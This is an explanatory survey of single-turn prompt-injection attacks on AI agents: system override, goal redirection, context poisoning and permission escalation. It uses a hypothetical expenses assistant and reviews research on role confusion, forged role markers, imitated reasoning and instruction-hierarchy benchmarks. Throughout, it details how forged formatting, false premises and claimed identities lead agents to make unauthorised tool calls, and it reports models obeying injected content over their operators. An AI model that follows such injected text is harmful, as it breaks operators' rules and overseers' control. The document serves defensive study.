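# Single-turn attacks on AI agents: context poisoning, goal redirection, system override and permission escalation

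## Agents, message roles and the four attacks

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, in which it can call tools, read the results and act again. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code, book travel and process payments. An agent reads its operator's rules, its user's request and any documents it has fetched as one stream of text, and anyone who can add text to that stream may be able to change what the agent does next. Security researchers call this prompt injection. One hostile message or document can be enough. An attacker can disguise it as a command from the operator, or use it to change the agent's task, plant false background information or claim permissions the attacker lacks. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, note that OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have both said since late 2025 that defenders can contain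 prompt injection but cannot eliminate it.

### The agent loop

The harness is the ordinary software around the model that assembles its input and carries out its tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from its instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another call.

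The context is all the text the model reads before its next step, and it grows with every step. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one so that the servers can reuse earlier computation. A hostile sentence that enters at the third step is therefore still there at the thirtieth, unless the harness has replaced the history with a shorter version to save space. A turn is everything between a user's message and the agent's reply, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls within one. In a single-turn attack, the attacker contributes one message or one piece of content, however many steps the agent then takes.

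Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, write a step of the loop as a function. In simplified notation:

T = A(S, U, H, C)

Here A is the agent, S the system instruction, U the user's request, H the history of earlier tool calls and their results, and C content from outside, such as an email or a web page. The output T is the name of a tool with its arguments, or nothing if the model calls no tool. S, U, H and C are all inputs to the same function, and nothing in its form gives S more weight than C.

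A hypothetical expenses assistant can approve payments, but its operator's rules require a manager's approval, recorded in the company's approvals database, for any payment above £500. It has three tools: one opens a claim with its attachments, one looks up approvals, and one sends money. A claim for £4,800 arrives, and no manager has approved it. Without an attack, the model calls the first tool and the harness adds the claim to the context. The model then looks for an approval, the harness adds an empty result, and the model replies that a manager must approve the claim first. An attacker wants the model to call the payment tool with £4,800 in the amount field instead of sending that reply.

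### Roles and the instruction hierarchy

The harness labels each piece of context with a role, such as system, user, assistant or tool, to help the model tell its inputs apart. The role gives the text's origin and affects how much weight the text should carry. Bolin lists four roles for the messages in a Codex prompt, in decreasing order of priority: system, developer, user and assistant. Codex puts its description of the permitted folders and network access in a developer message, and the user's request in a user message. In the expenses assistant, the £500 rule has the system role, an employee's chat message has the user role, and the text of a claim comes back from a tool.

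The instruction hierarchy is the rule that system instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in tool results. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives each instruction an authority level and directs the model to favour the higher one in a conflict. Many higher-level instructions are nonetheless defaults that users or developers may override, which OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates from root-level rules. An employee may ask the expenses assistant to shorten its replies but not to drop the £500 rule, so the model has to work out whether an instruction can be overridden before it can apply the ranking.

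Damianakis and Psounis condensed several vendors' documents into tiers of authority. The model maker's hard rules rank highest, followed by the platform's system prompt, the developer's prompt, and the user's message. The lowest tier has no authority and includes tool outputs, web pages, retrieved documents, uploaded files, messages from other agents, and text quoted inside a user's message. A message's role therefore doesn't determine the authority of all the text in it. When an employee pastes an invoice into the chat, for example, the invoice arrives under the user role, but the agent should not treat its wording as instructions. The tiers are not an industry standard, and vendors disagree about how to rank the assistant's own earlier messages.

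A hierarchy of this kind describes how a model should behave. Whether a model follows the hierarchy depends on its training and on whether it correctly identifies the source of text that appears to come from somewhere else.

### Injection and jailbreaks

In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the hostile text. In indirect injection, the user is honest, and the attacker puts the text in something the agent later reads. In the notation above, the attacker adds words to U or C, and in the threat model of Ying and colleagues cannot alter the system instruction, the model or the tools. For example, a dishonest employee attempts direct injection by arguing with the expenses assistant in the chat window. A supplier attempts indirect injection by putting the same argument in small print on an invoice, which an honest employee then submits. The supplier's attack should be harder because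 a user starts with some authority and a document has none.

Damianakis and Psounis distinguish jailbreaks from injections. A jailbreak attacks the model's own safety training to extract content that the model has learned to refuse, while an injection overrides the instructions of an application or a user. A single attack can do both. Getting forbidden content out of a model that has no system prompt is only a jailbreak, because there is no instruction to override. Making a translation tool write computer code is only an injection, because code is harmless and only the application's rules forbid it.

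The expenses claim is the same kind of case as the translation tool. Paying an employee £4,800 is ordinary and is wrong here only because it breaks the operator's rule, so a model's training to refuse dangerous requests is unlikely to make it refuse the payment.

The distinction between "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" is not settled, even within OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used software security standards. OWASP's earlier *LLM01* entry gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct injection, while its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection. A success rate for "injection" may therefore include attempts to extract forbidden content, so a reader has to check what it covers before comparing it with another rate.

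### The four attacks

The names of the four attacks come from DeepTeam, an open-source testing tool made by Confident AI. A tester picks a weakness to probe, such as an agent exceeding its authority, and DeepTeam generates a request that would expose it. An attack method then rewrites the request to make it more persuasive or harder to recognise, and a language model grades the result as pass or fail. Confident AI's *The LLM Red Teaming Framework* lists 22 single-turn methods, including system override, goal redirection, context poisoning and permission escalation.

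System override presents hostile text as a legitimate system command. With the expenses assistant, the claim would include a notice, formatted like the operator's configuration, saying that a new rule has replaced the £500 limit. The model then treats the limit as obsolete, so the attacker does not have to persuade it to disobey. A defender could notice that text that looks like a system message arrived through the chat or inside a document.

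Goal redirection reframes the agent's task so that it pursues an outcome nobody authorised. Without mentioning the £500 rule, the attacker can write that the job is now to clear the backlog of unpaid claims before the month closes. The assistant then treats the £4,800 claim as one more item to clear. The attack leaves a mismatch between request and action, because someone asked the assistant to check a claim and it paid the claim instead.

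In context poisoning, the attacker leaves the rule and the task unchanged but supplies a false fact. Here, the attacker adds a note to the claim stating that the manager has already approved it. If the model accepts the note as true, paying the claim appears to comply with the rule, even though the approvals database has no matching entry. The note need not contain a command, so it is hard to catch with a filter that searches for commands. Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (2026) shows the same mechanism in a fictional travel assistant that the consultancy built for testing. A hotel owner's database record contained a false official notice that the town's other hotels had lost their licences. When a later user asked which hotels were available, the assistant named only that owner's hotel and repeated the false information about the licences.

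In permission escalation, an attacker gets the agent to take actions reserved for other people by misleading it about who it is serving. For example, the person submitting the claim writes as the finance director, who could normally approve a payment of that size, but the login record shows a junior employee's account.

All four attacks try to get the model to make the same tool call, a payment of £4,800 with no approval on record. For each attack to work, the model has to be wrong about a different thing: which rules apply, what its task is, what the facts are, or who is asking.

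### Where the labels overlap

These four labels come from the testing tool DeepTeam, and they can overlap. For example, an attacker who poses as a finance director and says that the manager has already approved the claim combines two attacks in one sentence. DeepTeam also lists related attacks. "Authority Escalation" presents a request as coming from someone in a position of power, which is hard to tell apart from permission escalation. "Synthetic Context Injection" fabricates system context, so it has features of both system override and context poisoning. "Embedded Instruction JSON" hides an attack inside realistic structured data and could carry any of the four.

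Researchers have no common vocabulary to fall back on. Damianakis and Psounis surveyed more than twenty public datasets of prompt injections and found no standardised set of attack categories in any of them. Their own proposal, PIAtlas, dates from October 2026 and sorts attacks by construction. It holds the attacker's request fixed and asks which other part of the text the attacker has changed to win compliance. That gives six classes:

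- F1, instruction manipulation, works on the command itself, for example by cancelling earlier instructions or adding a step to the task.
- F2, structural spoofing, works on the apparent source, through fake role tags, invented conversation turns or counterfeit tool results.
- F3, obfuscation, makes the text harder to inspect while keeping its meaning, as encoding and translation do.
- F4, social engineering, gives a reason to comply, such as authority, urgency, consent or a false premise.
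- F5, scenario framing, changes the situation, with a persona, a fiction or a claim that the model has entered another mode.
- F6, output coercion, constrains the response, for instance by forbidding a refusal.

Each class labels a stretch of text, so one attack can have several classes. PIAtlas also has rules for hard cases. For example, an attacker who claims authority is using F2 if the claim relies on fake tags or fake tool output, and F4 if it is made in prose. The table applies these rules to the four attacks and adds the nearest entry in the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) compiled with more than 100 contributors.

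| Attack | False belief in the expenses example | PIAtlas class | Nearest OWASP risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| System override | A new rule has replaced the £500 limit | F2 if the notice imitates system formatting, F4 if it claims authority in prose, F5 if it announces a new mode | ASI01, agent goal hijack |
| Goal redirection | The task is to clear the backlog | F1 for the new task, with F4 if urgency supports it | ASI01, agent goal hijack |
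| Context poisoning | The manager has already approved | F4 for a false premise in prose, F2 for a counterfeit approval record | ASI06, memory and context poisoning |
| Permission escalation | The sender is the finance director | F4 for a claim in prose, F2 for a forged identity field | ASI03, identity and privilege abuse |

Of the four attacks, context poisoning fits PIAtlas least well, because the scheme assumes that every injection gives an instruction. A false note about an approval, for example, may not contain one.

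The match with OWASP is looser still, because its list describes what goes wrong in a system more than how the attacker words a message. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) presents ASI06 as poisoned memory that changes behaviour long after the first interaction, whereas a false note in one claim may not last beyond that claim. It illustrates ASI03 with leaked credentials, but a person who merely types a job title has stolen nothing. A single attack can also fall under more than one OWASP category. In tests that Milliman commissioned, an attacker combined a fake system instruction with a story of personal hardship, and in a follow-up turn the travel assistant confirmed a free night. Milliman filed that finding under both goal hijack and ASI09, the exploitation of human-agent trust.

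### Attack success rate

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of test cases, in which the attacker achieves their aim. A model can respond differently to the same input on different runs, so Damianakis and Psounis define success as the probability that a fixed yes-or-no judge finds the attacker's objective met in the response. For the expenses assistant, a judge that read only the reply could mistake a promise to pay for a payment. The judge can be exact if it checks whether the payment tool sent £4,800 without a recorded approval.

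More attempts give an attacker a better chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt independently succeeds 10% of the time, the chance that three attempts all fail is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so at least one succeeds 27.1% of the time. For a success rate p and n attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives 65.1% for ten attempts at 10%. Even at 2%, roughly the share of distinct submissions that succeeded in the public competitions Damianakis and Psounis collected, an attacker needs 35 independent attempts for a better-than-even chance.

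Independence is a strong assumption. If a 10% rate means that one claim in ten always gets through and the other nine never do, sending the same claim three times doesn't improve its chances. An attacker who studies each refusal and rewrites the message may do better than 27.1%. A published rate is hard to interpret without the number of tries per case.

Attack success also depends on wording. Ying and colleagues tested seven wordings of indirect injection against undefended agents in AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, Slack and workplace tasks that yielded 629 attack cases. Six of the wordings succeeded between 2.1% and 3.6% of the time and the seventh 45.1%, so the average of 8.8% is not representative of any of them. The seventh wording presents the injection as an important message from the user, inside a tag that marks it as a notice, which combines F4 and F2 in PIAtlas terms.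 The same seven strategies succeeded between 83% and 97% of the time as direct injections on a separate set of language tasks. The two sets of tasks differ too much to attribute the whole gap to direct access.

### Kinds of study

Researchers study the four attacks with different methods, which produce different kinds of evidence. Some researchers measure how a model internally represents the source of a text. These measurements can explain why a forged format works, but they don't show how often attackers succeed with one. For system override, the clearest evidence comes from controlled experiments that put two conflicting instructions in a short prompt and vary one feature at a time. Goal redirection needs longer runs, so researchers build simulated workplaces with mock inboxes and bank accounts and check whether the agent makes the harmful tool call. Demonstrations on real products establish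 that context poisoning got past a company's protections on a given date, but they don't provide a success rate. Tests of permission escalation compare what a sender claims to be with what the access rules allow.

Competition logs and incident reports record attackers who chose their own methods, but incident reports leave out attempts nobody noticed. Trials of defences compare agents with and without a protection, such as training on the hierarchy, a detector that screens text, or a check on tool calls outside the model. These trials have to count the ordinary tasks the protection disrupts as well as the attacks it stops. Their results also depend on whether the attacks were adaptive, meaning that the attacker designed them with knowledge of the defence.

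## Measurements inside models: why formatted text can steer an agent's plan

In the standard agent loop, the same model reads the expenses claim and decides whether to pay it, and it bases that decision on its whole context, not just the trusted text. Researchers have begun to measure what happens inside the model between reading and deciding. Their results help explain why text that only looks like a user's request can change what an agent does, but the results differ on which features of the text matter most.

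### One prediction from the whole context

A language model breaks its context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and updates the list through a series of layers, drawing on the tokens that came before. The model uses the last token's hidden state to predict the next token. A tool call is a series of tokens predicted this way, in a format that the harness recognises. If the model writes a plan first, it produces the plan in the same way, and the plan becomes part of the context.

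The choice of tool can be read from these hidden states. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers averaged the hidden state at the end of the prompt over a few example requests for each tool, then added the difference between two tools' averages to the hidden state of a new request. Across eight models, this switched the call to the other tool in 56% to 78% of the tool pairs held back for testing. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) compared pairs of prompts that differed only in the verb of the request, and found that the decision whether to call any tool passes through a similarly compact signal. Neither experiment involved an attack, but they show that the model makes the decision in the same computation that processes the rules, the tool descriptions and the request.

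Conventional software can keep instructions fully separate from data. In a parameterised database query, the programmer fixes the command and leaves slots for values. If a customer types a database command into the surname field, the database looks for a customer with that surname. A technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) contrasted this with language models, as ITPro reported in *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. The NCSC warns developers in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current models enforce no such boundary inside a prompt.

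The context contains enough information to tell sources apart. Harnesses mark where messages begin and end with reserved tokens, which are markers in the model's vocabulary that only the harness should insert. If a supplier types a marker's name into an invoice, the software normally converts it into ordinary text tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model could identify the source of any passage by finding the most recent reserved token and reading the role name after it. The paper proves that a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, needs only two layers to do this. Models therefore have the capacity to identify sources this way, but they don't necessarily learn to do it.

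A harness can also get the label wrong. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes attacks in which the harness places outside content at a higher instruction level, so the attacker doesn't need to confuse the model.

### How role probes work

Role confusion occurs when a model misjudges the source of text because of the text's wording or format. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) introduces role probes to measure it. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label, here a role, from a model's hidden state.

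Real conversations make poor training data for a role probe. User messages carry the user tag and also sound like users, so a probe could learn to recognise the style rather than the tag. Ye and colleagues instead took 250 passages of ordinary text, mostly from the web, and wrapped each one in five role tags: system, user, assistant, tool, and the model's own reasoning. The five copies had identical words, so any difference the probe learned had to come from the tag. They also added random filler so that a passage's position wouldn't reveal its role.

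For a token t with hidden state hₜ, the probe gives a probability for each role. The probability of the user role is the token's "Userness":

Userness(t) = P(user | hₜ)

The average over a passage shows how strongly the model represents that passage as user text. Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it could identify the tags around neutral passages it had not seen and the roles in real conversations, even though its training data contained no real conversations.

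Ye and colleagues then changed the tags on a conversation about growing tomatoes, using OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. The model's reasoning scored 85% on the probe's reasoning scale with the correct tags and 83% without any tags. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning still scored 85%, and its Userness was 2%. They had trained the probe only on tags, but it responded to style. They concluded that the model represents "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in nearly the same way.

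In a second test, closer to an attack on an agent, the researchers placed user messages from 200 real conversations inside tool tags, as if they had come from a web page. Userness stayed between 76% and 88% on all four models tested, compared with 84% to almost 100% under the correct tags. It should have fallen to about zero if the tags determined how the models represented the text. The score for the tool role never exceeded 20%.

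The tool tag lowered Userness by 12 points on gpt-oss-20b and by 3 points on the larger gpt-oss-120b. Ye and colleagues' claim that the boundary between roles does not exist in the model's internal representation is therefore slightly too strong, but an effect that small provides no protection. In the expenses example, the model could still register a sentence on an invoice as an employee's request if it reads like one, even though the harness had correctly labelled the invoice as a tool result.

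### Does role confusion predict successful attacks?

Ye and colleagues first tested jailbreaks that imitate a model's own reasoning. They added the imitation text to 313 harmful requests and sent them to six OpenAI models. To isolate the effect of style, they had another language model rewrite each text, keeping the argument but removing the imitated style. Average attack success fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the text's score on the reasoning scale fell from 79% to 29%, while the model's genuine reasoning scored 68%.

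The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. If the models had weighed the text as a stranger's argument, the absurd versions should have done much worse.

The same kind of imitation worked on agents. Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to upload a file of credentials. The command alone succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts on most models and 26% on gpt-oss-20b. With imitated reasoning added, it succeeded in 56% to 70%. Ye and colleagues attribute the low rates for plain commands to memorisation, meaning that the models had learned to recognise familiar attacks rather than to track where text came from.

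To test ordinary injections without imitated reasoning, the researchers ran 1,000 further attempts on gpt-oss-20b. They used the same hidden command each time but placed it in 212 different framings, some of which attributed it to the user and some to a tool. They measured the command's Userness before the agent wrote anything. The agent uploaded the file in 2% of attempts in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest.

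Userness still predicted success when Ye and colleagues fitted a regression that controlled for the role named in each framing. Its coefficient of 6.01 means that a rise of ten percentage points in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. This makes it less likely that framings naming the user are simply better attacks and that Userness rises alongside them without contributing anything. It doesn't rule that out, because two framings that name the same role can still differ in other ways. The 1,000 attempts also come from a single model that was unusually easy to attack.

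Role confusion matters only when an attack depends on who appears to be speaking. A false note that a manager has approved a claim can mislead an agent even when the agent correctly identifies the note as tool output, because agents are supposed to take facts from tool output.

### Content cues and structure cues

Edelman and colleagues distinguish two kinds of evidence a model could use to tell who wrote a message. Content cues are the style and meaning of the words; for example, a short request suggests a user, and a block of structured data suggests a tool. Structure cues are the markers and role names around a message. Reserved tokens are reliable structure cues, but a model may also respond to ordinary text that resembles them.

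The researchers used both kinds of cue to impersonate the user inside tool results, an attack they call role spoofing. They tested it on AgentDojo's simulated workplace tasks, with more than 100 random pairings of a user's task and an attacker's task per model. Some of AgentDojo's malicious tasks are so blatant that a model may refuse them even when its real user asks. A low success rate could therefore mean either that the model spotted the impostor or that it would have refused anyone. To tell these apart, Edelman and colleagues also had the real user request each malicious task, then divided the injection's success rate by the success rate of the user's requests.

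| Model | Task done when the user asks | Task done when injected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |

A ratio near 100% means that the model followed injected instructions about as often as its user's. A high ratio doesn't imply a high attack success rate. Claude Opus 5 has the highest ratio in the table, 103.6%, but carried out fewer than a third of the injected tasks. That ratio is within the margin of error of 100%, and Edelman and colleagues doubt that the model obeys injections more readily than users.

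The test conditions favoured the attacker. AgentDojo normally converts tool results into a format that alters some characters, and Edelman and colleagues turned this off so that the injected text arrived intact. With the default format restored, the ratio for GPT-5.4 was still 86.6%, but the attack did not work on Claude Opus 5. When they changed the tool results to JSON, another common format, the ratios were 82.6% and 83.6%. A seemingly minor choice in the harness can therefore determine whether a particular attack works without making the model any better at identifying sources.

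Edelman and colleagues also built a simpler set of tasks, such as filing emails and editing calendars, in which the user's and the attacker's requests came from the same pool. The attack succeeded more than 98% of the time on five models and 72.5% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ranking was different in AgentDojo, where Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most vulnerable models and Claude Opus 4.8 was the least vulnerable. Resistance to role spoofing seems to depend on the setting as well as the model.

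An attacker who poses as the user gains only the user's authority. Employees aren't allowed to waive the £500 limit, so an expenses claim that the assistant mistakes for an employee's message should not be enough to release £4,800. It might be enough to make the assistant forward someone's earlier claims, if employees can request that. To remove the limit, the attacker would have to make the assistant mistake the text for a system instruction.

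The AgentDojo attacks combined false content with false structure, so their results don't show which one misled the models. Edelman and colleagues separated the two by asking models who had written a passage in a conversation. In one version, they put text from several real messages by different authors into a single message, without any fake markers. In the other, they filled the messages with random web text, which gave no clue to the author, and put fake markers around some of it. Gemini 3.6 Flash almost never made a mistake because of misleading content but failed when the structure was false. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with false structure alone. The results changed with the exact wording of the question, so these differences between models aren't fixed.

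This complicates Ye and colleagues' emphasis on style. In their conversation experiments, style outweighed genuine tags, but they did not test it against counterfeit structure. In their 1,000 agent attempts, where style played little part, the framings with the highest Userness were mostly imitations of chat formatting. Their data therefore fit the view that models use a mixture of cues. Style can be enough to mislead the models they probed, but removing it from untrusted text would leave an attacker with other options.

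### How training can move the weakness

Edelman and colleagues use a simple score to show how the cues might combine. In simplified notation:

z = (1 − w)C + wr

The model attributes a message to the user if z is positive and to a tool if z is negative. C is the evidence from content and is positive when the words are more typical of users than of tools. The latest role marker sets r to +1 for a user and −1 for a tool. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much structure counts.

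Suppose an invoice contains a sentence that sounds strongly like a user (C = 2) under a genuine tool marker (r = −1). If w is 0.5, the score is 0.5 and the model wrongly attributes the sentence to the user. Raising w to 0.8 lowers the score to −0.4, which corrects the attribution. But if the model also accepts counterfeit markers, an attacker can change r to +1. The score at w = 0.8 is then 1.2, and the model attributes the sentence to the user again despite the greater weight on structure.

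Ordinary training doesn't determine whether a model will treat imitation markers as real. Edelman and colleagues prove that, in their two-layer design, a version that accepts them and one that ignores them make the same predictions on any conversation without imitations. Training on such conversations therefore cannot favour the safe version.

They then trained small two-layer models on artificial conversations to see which cues the models would learn to use. User and tool messages drew their tokens from different distributions, so content gave a clue to the author. The training had three stages:

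1. In pretraining, 90% of the conversations had no markers at all and 10% had markers made of ordinary tokens.
2. In instruction tuning, every message had genuine reserved tokens around it.
3. In adversarial training, half of the conversations included messages whose content imitated the other role, and the models learned to respond according to the true role.

After the second stage, the models handled normal conversations almost perfectly and resisted fake role markers, but imitated content misled them. After the third stage, they resisted imitated content, but fake role markers misled them. Attacks that used both cues worked after both stages, though slightly less often after adversarial training. The models' attention, which shows the tokens they drew on most, had moved from the words of nearby messages to role markers, real or fake.

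Toy models are far from commercial ones, so Edelman and colleagues ran a similar check on Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The task was to name a passage's author, and the original model got every misleading case wrong. A copy trained against misleading content answered all new cases of that kind correctly, but only 36.2% of cases with unfamiliar counterfeit markers and none that imitated Qwen's own format. A second copy, trained against counterfeit markers, answered every new case of false structure correctly but got every case of misleading content wrong.

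If commercial models behave the same way, a developer could train a model to pass a test made up of persuasive requests and still leave it just as exposed to false formatting. However, the Qwen experiment measured answers about authorship, not tool calls.

### When the system and the user disagree

Models can also fail to follow the instruction hierarchy when every label is genuine. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, one from the system and one from the user. For example, the system might ask for a reply in plain English and the user for one in JSON. Each pair was simple enough for a program to check which instruction the model had followed.

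The models obeyed either instruction at least 94% of the time when it appeared alone. When the two conflicted, the models followed the system instruction in 10% to 96% of responses, depending on the model. Balp-Straffon and colleagues also put both instructions in the user's message, to see which one each model favoured when both had the same role. Giving an instruction the system role made three models more likely to follow it and three less likely, and it made almost no difference to the other two.

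The lowest figure, 10%, was for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes on its hidden states at the end of the prompt, before it had written a reply. The best probe predicted which of the conflicting instructions the model would follow with 97% accuracy. Because some conflicts nearly always go the same way, a better baseline than 50% chance is a classifier that knew only which instructions were in conflict and how they were phrased, which reached 80%. The hidden states therefore held a good deal of information beyond the type and phrasing of the conflict, even in a model that rarely obeyed the system.

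A successful probe shows that information is present in the hidden states, but not that the model uses it, because the signal could be a by-product of a decision made elsewhere. A speedometer's needle tracks a car's speed, but moving the needle doesn't change the speed. To find out whether a signal affects behaviour, researchers have to alter it and see what the model does.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues did this by steering, which means adding chosen numbers to the model's hidden states while it writes. They tested four of the conflicts, each with the instructions assigned both ways round, giving eight cases. When they steered with the average of four probes, one for each conflict, the share of responses that followed the system instruction rose from 13.2% to 53.0%. They counted only coherent responses, because steering too hard can produce endless repetition that a checking program might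 score as obedience.

The direction that best separated the two outcomes was not the most effective for steering, raising compliance only to 0.156. Steering along the average of the four probes worked much better than using any one of them alone, but two of the eight cases did not improve.

This is evidence that changing the internal signal can change which instruction the model follows, but the steering experiment covered only one small model and four conflicts: JSON or plain text, bullets or numbers, past or present tense, and one greeting or another. None of them involved a tool call or a harmful action. It is still unknown whether steering would have the same effect in a conflict over the £500 rule.

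### Changing the role signal during attacks

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, ran a similar comparison for tool use. In one setting, the user asked the model to carry out a command. In the other, the user asked for a summary of a note containing the same command. A probe could tell the two apart even when the link between role and quotation marks was the reverse of what it had seen in training. It scored 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, while a classifier that saw only formatting, length and position scored about 0.51. Models therefore represent whether a command is to be carried out or read, not only how it looks.

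Yu and colleagues then took pairs of requests that needed different tools and copied one part of the hidden state from the first request to the second. The part they copied lay along the direction that separated instructions from data. In the later layers of Qwen-2.5-7B, this changed the choice of tool in 82% to 98% of pairs. Copying the rest of the hidden state instead changed it in 4% to 7%. In earlier layers the same edit had no effect, even though the probe could already detect the role there. The paired requests differed in the tool they needed but not in their role, so the experiment shows that the tool choice is sensitive to this direction, but not that the model normally uses the direction to judge authority.

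The effect did not carry over to realistic attacks. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, 34.6% of injections succeeded without intervention, and editing the hidden states along the same role direction barely changed that rate. Yu and colleagues lowered it to 21.2% by editing along a different direction, which they derived by comparing runs in which the agent obeyed an injection with runs in which it did not. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

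*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) tested the account of Ye and colleagues on two models. On gpt-oss-20b, successful injections had higher Userness than failed ones at all 12 layers examined, and steering along the role direction changed how often attacks succeeded. On Qwen3-30B, Userness did not predict success, and steering along the role direction at a comparable strength had no effect. Russinovich also found a direction that separated attacks cleanly but did not influence them. The success rate was 0.299 with steering along that direction and 0.303 without it.

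Ye and colleagues found that four models, including Qwen3-30B, registered user-style text inside tool tags as user text. On Qwen3-30B the text had a Userness of 76%, but changing this signal did not change the outcome of attacks. Ye and colleagues ran all 1,000 of their agent attempts on gpt-oss-20b, the model on which Russinovich confirmed the link between role confusion and successful attacks. The evidence that role confusion causes injections to succeed is therefore strong for gpt-oss-20b, but on other models it may only accompany whatever makes an attack succeed.

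## Controlled instruction conflicts: system override

An attacker can attempt system override by declaring a new rule in ordinary words or by formatting hostile text to look as if the harness had inserted it. Researchers study both methods by giving a model two conflicting instructions and recording which one it follows.

### A declared rule and a forged message

Suppose an employee submits the £4,800 claim with a notice saying that the finance department has withdrawn the £500 limit. The operator's rule is in the system message at the start of the context. When the assistant opens the claim, the harness adds the notice to the context as part of a tool result. A model that follows the instruction hierarchy treats the notice as a statement in a document and looks up the approval. But a model can mistake the notice for the latest policy and pay the claim, even if it correctly identifies where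 the notice came from.

To forge a message, the attacker puts characters before the notice that imitate the end of a tool result and the start of a system message. The harness still labels all of this text as a tool result, but the model may interpret the notice as a separate message from the operator. This version of the attack depends on that role confusion. When it works, a model that faithfully follows the instruction hierarchy will obey the attacker because it treats the notice as having the operator's authority.

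The evidence of a declared rule is a policy statement in a document that has no authority to set policy. A forged message instead leaves marker characters where there should be only data.

### How often the higher instruction wins

*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), released in July 2026 by researchers at the security company HiddenLayer, tests declared conflicts with 2,688 scenarios. In 499 of them, a user contests a system rule, for example by asking for a word that the system prompt forbids. In another 1,824, text returned by a tool conflicts with the user's request, for example when an email contains an instruction to reply in a different language. The remaining 365 are controls with no conflict.

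The researchers ran every scenario five times on 32 model configurations, some of which were the same model with different reasoning settings. They measured compliance, the share of conflicts in which the model followed the higher-ranking instruction, weighting each kind of rule equally. Programs checked the replies and tool calls, with help from a language model where the meaning of a reply mattered. The language model's labels matched human labels on all 300 responses in a validation sample.

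On average, models complied with system rules 84.6% of the time when user instructions conflicted with them, and with user instructions 69.6% of the time when tool content conflicted with those. In controls without a conflict, the models passed 96.6% and 98.3% of the tests respectively, so few of the failures occurred because the models couldn't do the task. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%.

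| Model | User contests a system rule | Tool content contests the user | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 98.3% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% | 96.5% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 71.9% | 79.1% |
| Grok 4.20, reasoning on | 92.7% | 61.2% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% | 52.4% |
| Qwen 3 235B-A22B | 60.4% | 5.4% | 32.9% |

Grok 4.20 kept to system rules about as often as Claude Opus 4.6 when users contested them, but it followed hostile tool content in more than a third of cases, so one score cannot substitute for the other. Neither set of scenarios exactly matches the expenses notice, in which a document contests a system rule. If an employee typed the same notice into the chat, the conflict would be between a user and a system rule, as in the first set.

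### Which rules hold

Compliance also depended on what the rule was about. When users contested system rules, models did best at staying on permitted topics (93.8%) and worst at following limits on which tools they could call (71.0%). Much of that weakness came from bans on all tools, which models followed only 53.2% of the time, compared with 89.5% for bans on a single named tool.

The £500 limit belongs to a different category, because it allows the assistant to use the payment tool but restricts the amount it can enter. Compliance with rules about tool arguments averaged 91.5%, which implies a breach in roughly one contested case in twelve. That is low compliance for a rule about money, though it would be high for a rule about tone. Results varied widely between models. GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning broke none of these rules, and GLM 4.7 Flash broke about a third of them.

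When the conflicting instructions came from tool content, models protected confidential information 80.3% of the time and resisted unauthorised tool calls 77.7% of the time, but kept to the response format the user would expect only 49.8% of the time. They refused to close other customers' support tickets in 94.0% of cases, but resisted instructions to misreport a tool's output in only 45.4%.

The vast majority of the conflicts involve requests that would be harmless on their own, such as replying in capital letters. McCauley and colleagues chose them so that the benchmark would measure obedience to the hierarchy rather than a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. The failure rate of about 30% in the tool-content conflicts therefore probably overstates how often the same models would carry out a blatantly harmful injected action. The rate is more relevant to the expenses assistant,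 because paying a claim is also an ordinary action.

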